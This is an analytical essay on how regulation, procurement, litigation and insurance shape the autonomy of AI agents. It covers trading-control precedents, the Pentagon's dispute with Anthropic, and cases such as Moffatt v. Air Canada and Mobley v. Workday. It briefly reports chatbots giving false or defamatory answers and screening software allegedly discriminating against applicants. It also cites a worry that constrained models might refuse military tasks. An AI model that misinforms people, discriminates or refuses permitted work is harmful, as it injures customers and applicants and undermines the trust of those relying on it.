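Since 2015, another SEC rule, Regulation SCI, has required exchanges and operators of other central systems to test their technology, keep backups and report failures. It doesn't cover most brokers, including those such as Knight. The SEC proposed in 2023 to extend it to the largest brokers but withdrew the proposal in 2025. European rules go further for trading firms, which since 2018 have had to test algorithms before using them, monitor them in real time and be able to cancel all their orders at once.

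Serious failures have continued. In 2016 the SEC fined Merrill Lynch $12.5 million for setting controls too loose to work. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill's limit was 5 million shares per order. Firms can set ineffective limits like this when a rule requires a limit without specifying how tight it must be.

A mistake at Citigroup in London in May 2022 gives a better idea of which safeguards work. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's hard limits automatically blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an algorithm that sold shares in pieces, and $1.4 billion was sold before the trader cancelled the order. The warnings stopped none of it. A pop-up window had listed 711 of them, but the trader could dismiss it without reading them all, much as programmers approve permission prompts by habit. British regulators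 fined Citigroup £62 million in 2024.

Accidents that make the news are a poor measure of how well safeguards work, because blocked orders rarely attract attention. But naked access went from a common service to an illegal one within a few years, even though every broker had once had a commercial reason to offer it.

### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

Traders gave up human approval of individual orders long ago, and the SEC didn't try to bring it back. It required automatic limits that software can apply in microseconds, with people setting and reviewing them. A shop could do the same by capping what its refund agent can pay out in a day. Such a cap should be easier to keep under competition than a trading check, because a shopper won't notice even a one-second delay. Shops are under pressure to save wages, which threatens human reviewers much more than automatic limits.

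The two fields differ in who bears the losses. Knight bore most of the cost of its mistake, although some other investors got worse prices that morning and others got better ones. Knight still overlooked a risk that nearly destroyed it, which suggests that firms won't always guard against rare disasters, even when they would bear the losses themselves. Firms have even less incentive to prevent mistakes that cost them nothing, such as wrongly refused refunds.

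Regulators can also see far more of what happens in trading than of what AI agents do inside companies. Exchanges record the orders they receive, timed to a tiny fraction of a second, and brokers must keep a written description of their controls for the SEC to inspect. When the SEC investigated Knight, it identified the one server the technician had missed. A company's records of what its AI agents did are usually private, so outsiders may not know there is anything to investigate.

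Finally, every order to an American exchange has to go through one of a limited number of brokers. By regulating about 1,375 of them, the SEC could reach thousands of trading firms without inspecting each one's software. AI agents have no single point where all their actions can be checked, since they can act through email, web browsers and a company's internal systems. Payments come closest. A bank or card company could block any refund above a set limit that a shop's agent tried to issue, just as a broker blocks a client's oversized order. But it couldn't stop the same agent from wrongly turning a customer away.

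## Do buyers' requirements push suppliers toward restraint?

Buyers can push suppliers toward restraint, but for AI agents they now ask mostly for records and responsible staff, and few of their requirements limit what an agent may do alone. A powerful buyer can also push against restraint. In 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic because the company refused to drop two limits on military use, and eight other companies agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

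### How one buyer can change a product for everyone

A procurement requirement is a condition that a buyer writes into a purchase or contract. Suppose a software company sells a refund agent to 5,000 small shops, and a supermarket chain offers to buy it too, but only if the agent keeps a secure log of every decision. The company builds the log to win the sale. Maintaining a separate version without the log for the shops would cost $400,000 a year, while storing logs for them would cost $30 per shop, or $150,000. The company therefore gives the shops the log too, although none of them asked for it.

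This is another example of the California effect, with the same limit. If the chain instead requires a person to approve refunds above $200, the company can turn that setting on for the chain alone.

Requirements can also spread when buyers copy each other. Drafting a contract for an unfamiliar technology is expensive, so a small council might borrow a clause from a government department. This suits suppliers, because one set of answers satisfies many customers.

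### Green buildings in California

The best evidence that public purchasing changes private behaviour comes from construction. Some Californian cities required their own new buildings, but not private developers' buildings, to be green. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) measured whether private developers nevertheless became more likely to use LEED, the US Green Building Council's standard for environmentally friendly buildings.

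Private LEED buildings multiplied in cities that adopted green procurement policies for public buildings. But these cities may have had greener residents and developers to begin with, so private LEED buildings might have multiplied there anyway. To address this, Simcoe and Toffel compared similar cities, followed them over time, and used instrumental variables, a method that relies on a factor that affects whether a city adopts a policy but has no other effect on private builders. The policies also led local suppliers to invest in green-building expertise. NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings* lists this as one of the study's two main findings.

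Suppliers' response to a city's orders helps explain how green building spreads to private projects. A developer won't seek LEED certification if no local architect knows the standard, and an architect won't learn it unless clients want it. A city that orders several green buildings gives architects a reason to learn, and private developers can then hire them.

This is much better evidence than a story about one influential buyer, but it measures the spread of a standard, not the energy that buildings saved. It also comes from an industry where a green design is mostly a one-off expense. Having a person approve an agent's payments costs money every day, so a shop that copied a government's approval rule would keep paying for as long as it kept the rule.

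The closest parallel with AI agents is probably outside testing. Few firms know how to test a refund agent by sending it fake requests, and few will learn until someone pays for such tests. If a government required them from its own suppliers, more firms could gain experience in testing, which would make tests cheaper for everyone else.

### What governments require

The European Union's AI Act puts duties directly on organisations that use AI for purposes the law classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Article 26 requires them to assign oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority", monitor the system, follow the supplier's instructions and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses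 such as hiring and credit.

The Act limits autonomy only loosely. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that a human overseer can ignore or reverse a decision and stop the system, but the overseer doesn't have to approve each decision. The main exception is systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most of these cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A typical shop's refund agent isn't high-risk, so none of these duties would apply to it.

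Deployers can't meet these duties without help from suppliers. A bank can't keep logs that its software doesn't produce, so it will have to ask for them when it buys. Suppliers may then give every customer the same logs, so this part of the law has a good chance of spreading outside Europe.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells US federal agencies how to use and buy AI. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 requires "human oversight, intervention, and accountability" for high-impact uses, those where AI is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must also test these systems before using them, assess their likely effects and, where practicable, include a fail-safe. Each agency decides what oversight is suitable, and its chief AI officer can waive the requirements.

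OMB's purchasing memorandum M-25-22 deals mainly with agencies' data, competition between suppliers and a preference for American AI. M-26-04, from December 2025, requires contracts for language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Neither focuses on limiting AI autonomy, so an agent could comply with both and still make every payment without a person's approval.

Contract terms could reach further because they bind suppliers. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the US government use. In March 2026 it published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), for all its contracts for AI capabilities. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026), the draft would have required contractors to disclose any AI system they used in performing a contract.

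The March draft would also have weakened suppliers' limits. According to Baker Botts, another law firm, the draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and overrode the supplier's own safety policies. It also made contractors responsible for their suppliers. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and bought access to its AI model by clicking "accept" on terms it couldn't negotiate. The company would have had to certify that the model's developer complied with the whole clause, but it had no way to make the developer comply.

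GSA published a much milder version of the clause on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the agency pulled back from the sweeping licence and replaced a ban on foreign AI components with a preference for American models. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes duties on data protection, intellectual property and ethical AI development. These duties would produce plenty of documents but would not limit how much an agent may do alone. The clause was still a proposal on 20 July, when *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) described it.

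Britain relies more on advice. The government's *AI Playbook* (2025) tells departments to have "meaningful human control at the right stages", but lets them decide which stages those are. A separate standard requires central government departments to publish records of some of the algorithms they use. A procurement note suggests questions that buyers can ask about a supplier's use of AI.

### What companies ask of each other

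Large companies usually send a new software supplier a security questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published one for AI products in 2025. Buyers can learn from the answers that a product has no log or no way to stop an agent, and then choose another supplier. But suppliers write the answers themselves, and one can say that its product has human oversight when there is very little.

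A certificate adds an outside auditor's opinion. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. A certified company must have a policy, assess its risks, choose controls and check whether they work. The auditor checks mainly that the company has a sound process and follows it. Each company sets its own limits, so two certified companies could give their agents very different amounts of freedom.

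Newer certificates cover the agent itself. AIUC-1, a standard launched by a start-up in 2025, requires regular outside tests of an agent and restrictions on unsafe use of tools. This is closer to what a buyer needs to know. However, the supplier usually chooses and pays the assessor, and the same arrangement produced false pollution reports in Gujarat.

A company can control its own staff's agents much more directly. An administrator can disable auto mode in Claude Code and block the mode that bypasses permission checks, and the software enforces these limits even if employees disagree with them. A buyer who insists on such controls therefore gains real power over autonomy, but can use it to allow more autonomy as well as to restrict it. Garner Health, for example, chose auto mode.

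| Requirement | Does it limit autonomy? | Does it demand records? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Partly, since a person must be able to step in | Yes |
| US memorandum on high-impact AI | Partly, but each agency decides how much | Yes |
| GSA's proposed clause | No | Yes |
| UK *AI Playbook* | It advises human control | Mostly through a separate standard |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, the company sets its own limits | Yes |
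| AIUC-1 | Partly, through restrictions on tools | Yes |
| Administrator settings | Yes, if the administrator chooses | Not by themselves |

There is little public data on how often buyers demand any of this, but the AI Agent Index found that data security certificates are common and published safety tests are rare. If large buyers regularly refused to sign without a safety test of the agent, more suppliers would probably advertise one. Some suppliers may show their results only to customers, though, so demand could be higher than the published tests suggest.

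### The Pentagon's demand for fewer limits

Anthropic was already a military supplier when the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. It describes a military usage policy that was looser than the one for ordinary customers. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations, among other things, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

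These limits existed only on paper. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the military used its model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two prohibitions, saying that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers by ordering the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services.

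The Pentagon had an understandable objection to a supplier's veto. One of its officials said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the military could call them in real time to request an exception, and a commander might reasonably not want to depend on a company answering the phone. Elected governments also have a better claim than companies to decide how an army fights. But a rule that permits anything lawful is only as strict as the law, which may not yet cover what a new technology can do.

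Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which can exclude a company from defence contracts, or might use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

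The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. This went much further than choosing another supplier, because it threatened Anthropic's sales to companies whose work with Claude had nothing to do with defence.

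More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's actions. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it at least half its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It made this estimate in a lawsuit in which a large loss helped its case.

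### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. In San Francisco, Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She cited an email from a senior Pentagon official to Amodei as evidence that officials didn't really fear sabotage. The official wrote "we are very close here" about a new contract the day after Hegseth had finalised the designation.

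The US Court of Appeals in Washington ruled the opposite way on the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the designation reasonable after Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority also took seriously Hegseth's warning that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. Lin had found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. But a model can also refuse a task because of how its developer trained it, so her finding doesn't fully answer Hegseth's warning.

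The Washington ruling leaves Anthropic excluded from military contracts, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban, which applied across government and to contractors' dealings with the company. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

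Anthropic might not regain the Pentagon's business even if it wins a final ruling. Lin stressed that the military is free to choose its suppliers, and her order doesn't require it to buy Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the military had nearly finished moving away from Anthropic.

### What rivals and customers did

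OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. OpenAI (2026) named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. It said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows "all lawful purposes". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says the company will run its safety software and provide its models only through the cloud, so that it can check whether anyone crosses its red lines. If that works, OpenAI could restrain the military more effectively than Anthropic's unenforceable prohibitions did. But the contract's limit on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the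 Pentagon can change its policy. The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI offered no proof that its red lines would hold.

Other companies then accepted the standard Anthropic had resisted, according to a New York Times report in the Miami Herald. The US Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, all of which agreed to provide AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The list shows that the Pentagon could easily replace a supplier that refused, but not how many companies gave up a restriction to win the work, since some may have wanted no limits in the first place.

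Outsiders cannot easily judge what each company conceded. The Intercept had to sue to obtain records used in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). A supplier that quietly drops a limit therefore risks little damage to its reputation.

A group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. This fits Amodei's view that careful practices appeal to AI researchers, but both companies kept their Pentagon contracts.

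Consumers also responded to Anthropic's refusal. Axios reported that its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days. The timing suggests that the dispute helped, but some people may just have heard of Claude for the first time. Downloads are also free. Anthropic would need about 417,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month for a full year to match $100 million, the most its Pentagon agreement could have paid in a year. It would need more than 8 million to replace $2 billion.

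Not all government agencies turned away from Anthropic either. According to April news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's new model with unusually strong hacking abilities. A supplier can keep limits that a buyer dislikes if no rival's product is as good, but few sellers of refund agents have that advantage.

### When a requirement becomes paperwork

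The Pentagon's demand was effective because it was specific, the Pentagon was prepared to stop buying, and other suppliers were ready to accept it. A buyer who wanted more restraint could use the same leverage. For example, a large retailer could refuse to buy any refund agent that lacks a daily spending cap. Suppliers would quickly add one, because a cap is easy to build and the retailer can test it in an afternoon.

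Buyers have little reason to insist on a safeguard that mainly protects other people, such as job applicants, so a law or an insurer may have to give them one.

Even a buyer who cares about oversight can get only a formality if the contract specifies an activity instead of a result. Suppose a retailer's contract with an outside firm that handles its refunds requires a person to approve every refund above $200. The firm can comply by hiring someone who approves every request without checking it. A better contract would let the retailer plant 100 fraudulent requests each quarter and withhold part of the fee if the reviewer approves more than 20. A reviewer who caught as little as the testers in Anthropic's study would satisfy the first contract but not the second.

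## Do courts make deployers pay for their agents' errors?

Courts and tribunals have mostly refused to let companies blame their AI for its mistakes, but have rarely made the companies pay much. For everyday errors, a company can usually expect to save more by dropping human review than it will lose in damages. Hiring may become an exception, because more than 15,000 people have joined a pending American case about AI screening of job applications.

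### When damages make review worthwhile

Companies take more care when they bear the harm themselves, so how carefully they check their agents' work depends heavily on how often harmed customers win compensation. A travel company's chatbot, for example, might answer 100,000 questions a year. Having staff check every answer at $1 each would cost $100,000 and catch 1,000 errors that would otherwise cost customers $150 each. If every harmed customer could recover that loss, dropping the checks would cost the company $150,000 in damages, so it would keep them. But if only one harmed customer in 20 claimed and won, the damages would be $7,500, and the company would save $92,500 by dropping the checks.

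Each successful claim would have to cost the company $3,000, or 20 times the harm, to restore the incentive. This figure follows the rule Polinsky and Shavell derived in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that damages should equal the harm divided by the chance that the company has to pay. Courts seldom award that much for ordinary carelessness.

In many cases the customer must also prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. One American test, from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. The travel company would fail this test if it dropped its checks, since they cost $100,000 and prevent $150,000 of harm.

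Courts also look at what other companies do, so a loose autonomy norm could make loose supervision seem reasonable. But common practice isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug companies didn't supply radios.

### Air Canada's chatbot

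In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied, but Air Canada refused because its actual policy ruled out claims after travel.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and he rejected that idea. He found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate. A link in the chatbot's answer led to the correct policy, but he saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the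 site against another.

Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. If checking each chatbot answer cost C$1, awards of this size would justify checking only if at least one answer in 812 led to an award.

The decision came from British Columbia's small claims tribunal, which, as Business Law Today points out, is not a court. The decision also leaves companies some room to defend themselves. Air Canada said its contract terms protected it but never produced them, so Rivers didn't have to decide whether well-written terms could have shifted the loss to the customer.

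### False statements about other people

German courts have taken a similar view of false statements about businesses and organisations. In May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held Google directly liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, so Google couldn't rely on the legal protection search engines have for other people's content. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the court rejected Google's argument that users were responsible for checking the answers.

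PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* describes a preliminary injunction, not a final ruling on damages. The injunction forbids Google to repeat specific claims about two publishers, and Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google is contesting the decision.

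Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* describes an earlier preliminary injunction, from Hamburg in September 2025. Grok, xAI's chatbot, had falsely claimed that taxpayers funded Campact, a campaign group. According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, xAI must stop Grok from repeating the claim.

Google and xAI each developed the AI they offered to the public. A ruling from the Higher Regional Court of Hamm is closer to the case of a shop that buys an agent from someone else. According to the summary in Ground News' *Court*, the ruling holds the company that operates a chatbot responsible for misleading statements, not the supplier of the technology.

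American courts may give more weight to warnings. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because ChatGPT had warned about errors and the journalist didn't believe the claim. The host also hadn't shown that the claim harmed him.

A Delaware case is still at an early stage. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July a judge let Robby Starbuck sue Google over false claims by its Bard chatbot, including accusations of sexual assault. The judge applied ordinary defamation law and left the new questions about AI for later. Starbuck settled a similar case against Meta on undisclosed terms, so it set no precedent.

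### When an agent makes a bad deal

An agent that buys or sells can also commit its deployer to a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every American state except New York has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A shop therefore can't escape a sale just because nobody approved it, although ordinary contract defences, such as an obvious mistake, may still help.

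In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency platform led B2C2's trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, arguing that they rested on a mistake B2C2 must have known about. Singapore's highest court looked at what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the program, found no such knowledge, and held that Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling the trades.

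That test suits a program that follows fixed rules but works less well for an AI agent that negotiates its own terms, because the agent may agree to a deal unlike any that people considered in advance. A spending limit would protect a deployer better than hoping a court will undo the purchase.

### Can the supplier be liable too?

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a company that supplies screening software can be liable for discrimination alongside the employers that use it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that employers using Workday's software rejected more than 100 of his applications. One rejection allegedly arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

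In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the main claims in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* proceed. She reasoned that federal discrimination laws cover "any agent" of an employer, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated the job of rejecting applicants to Workday. Lin saw no legal difference between delegating that job to software and delegating it to a person.

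She tested Workday's argument with an imaginary supplier whose software secretly rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know, so they aren't liable for intentional discrimination. If the supplier isn't liable either, nobody is. Treating the supplier as the employers' agent allows it to be held liable.

Lin was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she assumed that Mobley's factual claims were true. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective claim. Mobley had to meet a "low bar" for this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a sign of disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural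 grounds (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

The next decision will determine whether the applicants can keep suing together. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group bringing the age claim and to refuse group treatment for the other claims, which it says could cover millions of people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people who joined, and that applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. Lin will hear the motions on 9 March 2027.

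If Workday wins, the applicants could still sue individually, but few would, because the statistical evidence needed to show discrimination can cost far more than one person would recover.

Workday also says that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer make the decisions. If courts accept this defence, suppliers will have a reason to keep a person in the process, even one who approves every recommendation without reading it. That could shift responsibility to the employer without protecting applicants. Sellers notes that American regulators already hold employers responsible for bias in tools they buy.

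Many employers seem willing to take that risk. Sellers cites a survey by MyPerfectResume, a company that helps people write résumés, in which 73% of employers used AI in hiring decisions. Half said their tools automatically rejected up to 50% of applications before anyone saw them, although that could mean very few.

### What the new laws change

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make companies automatically liable. A customer must still prove the rest of the case, and the company can still argue that it took reasonable care or that something else caused the loss.

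*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since 1 October 2026, a narrower Connecticut law, SB 5, has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. Given how Rivers and Lin responded to similar arguments, such laws may change few outcomes, but they make the rule clear before a company decides how much to delegate.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive could matter more for developers. It treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation for harm caused by a defect without proving the manufacturer was negligent. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and, in some circumstances, presume that a complex product was defective. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

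But the directive covers only individuals who suffer physical or psychological injury, damage to private property, or loss of private data. It doesn't cover a wrongly refused refund, which is a purely financial loss, or a rejected job application. The manufacturer usually pays, so a shop that only uses an agent would rarely be liable under the directive, though it could be if it substantially modified the product. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence claims against deployers easier to prove.

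Some American politicians want to go further. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan proposal to hold both makers and users of advanced AI civilly and criminally liable when people misuse it.

A plan in Delaware could weaken liability instead. Claims Journal reports that in July 2026 officials there proposed a legal structure that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. Unlike Air Canada's chatbot, an agent running its own company might then be part of a separate legal entity. If that company had little money and its owners weren't personally liable, the owners could keep the profits from risky decisions while the people harmed recovered almost nothing. Ordinary companies already create this problem, so the plan's effect would depend largely on whether Delaware required the new firms to hold insurance or capital.

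### Contracts that move the loss

Developers usually limit what a deployer can recover from them. Software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Under such a cap, a shop that pays $6,000 a year for a refund agent could recover at most $6,000 if the agent wrongly paid out $200,000.

This leaves most of the loss with the company that chooses the agent's permissions, which gives the shop a reason to set a daily limit but gives the developer less reason to make the agent reliable. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms. After the 2025 ruling in Mobley, Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* advised employers to ask suppliers how they test for bias and to require contractual assurances about discrimination. A small employer may have to accept whatever the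 supplier offers.

Contracts between a supplier and an employer don't stop a rejected applicant from suing either of them. Customers are in a weaker position, because a company can put limits on their claims in the terms they accept. Many American companies require customers to take disputes to private arbitration individually. The Supreme Court upheld such a term in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a case that began with a charge of $30.22. Few people will pursue a claim that small on their own, even if they are sure to win.

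### Will insurers demand more care?

Insurance could make deployers more or less careful. If a policy covers every mistake and costs the same however a company supervises its agents, the company loses much of its reason to supervise them, a problem economists call moral hazard. An insurer can counter this by charging careful companies less. For example, if having a person approve large payments costs a company $4,000 but earns it a $5,000 discount, the company has a financial reason to do it.

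Some insurers have chosen not to cover the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and Claims Journal reported in July that interest in AI exclusions was growing. An exclusion leaves the deployer to pay for its mistakes. This encourages the deployer to be careful if it notices the exclusion and has enough money to lose.

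Other insurers see a new market. Since 2025, Armilla, a start-up, has offered cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when AI performs worse than expected. The company behind the AIUC-1 standard also offers insurance linked to its tests of agents. These insurers have a reason to find out which controls prevent claims, but they need enough claims to do so, and ordinary mistakes by agents have produced few public claims.

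In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (August 2026), Yuan, Wei and colleagues simulated a market of 300 firms over 300 days, with a language model making the firms' decisions. At the end, 84.38% of firms were using AI when insurance was available, compared with 74.97% when it wasn't. The average number of bankruptcies was 1.33 with insurance and 4.33 without it.

This result comes from three pairs of model runs, not from evidence about real firms. It suggests how insurance could spread the use of agents by making rare losses survivable. But Yuan and colleagues held moral hazard constant, so the simulation can't show whether insured firms would supervise their agents less. If they did, wider adoption could come with more harm to people outside the firms.

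### How large are the sums?

The largest payments so far have come from settlements, or from accidents in which someone died.

| Case | Stage | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Final decision | C$812.02 |
| Quoine v. B2C2 | Final ruling on liability | Left for later assessment |
| Walters v. OpenAI | Ruling for OpenAI without a trial | None |
| Munich ruling on Google | Preliminary injunction, which Google is contesting | Fines only for future breaches |
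| Campact v. xAI | Preliminary injunction | No damages |
| Starbuck v. Google | Early motion | None so far |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Settlement | Undisclosed |
| EEOC v. iTutorGroup | Settlement, 2023 | $365,000 |
| Louis v. SafeRent | Settlement, 2024 | About $2.3 million |
| Mobley v. Workday | Awaiting a decision on group claims | None so far |

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission accused iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, of programming its software to reject older job applicants. Renters said SafeRent's tenant-screening scores discriminated against Black and Hispanic people who used housing vouchers. Both companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. iTutorGroup's software followed a simple age limit, so its case offers little evidence of how courts would treat an agent that discriminates without anyone intending it.

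The settlement paid more than 200 applicants about $1,800 each. As a rough guide, 15,000 successful claims against Workday at that rate would cost about $27 million, or roughly 0.3% of its annual revenue of more than $8 billion. A million claims would cost $1.8 billion. Workday's financial risk therefore depends on how many people can sue together as well as on whether its software discriminated.

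Juries can award far more when people die. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a car using its Autopilot driver-assistance system killed a young woman and badly injured her companion. The jury put most of the blame on the driver, who had taken his eyes off the road to look for his phone, but held Tesla partly responsible. Tesla contested the verdict. A company whose agents control vehicles or medical equipment has good reason to worry about a similar verdict, unlike a shop whose agent sometimes refuses a valid refund.

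Weak enforcement reduces the pressure further. Mills notes that New York City can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day under its law on automated hiring tools. But when the state comptroller's auditors reviewed 32 companies in 2025, they found at least 17 possible violations where the city had found one.

Even large damages might not lead companies to bring back human approval, because companies can often prevent the harm more cheaply in other ways. Air Canada could have avoided Moffatt's claim by correcting its chatbot's answer about bereavement fares, without having anyone approve each reply.
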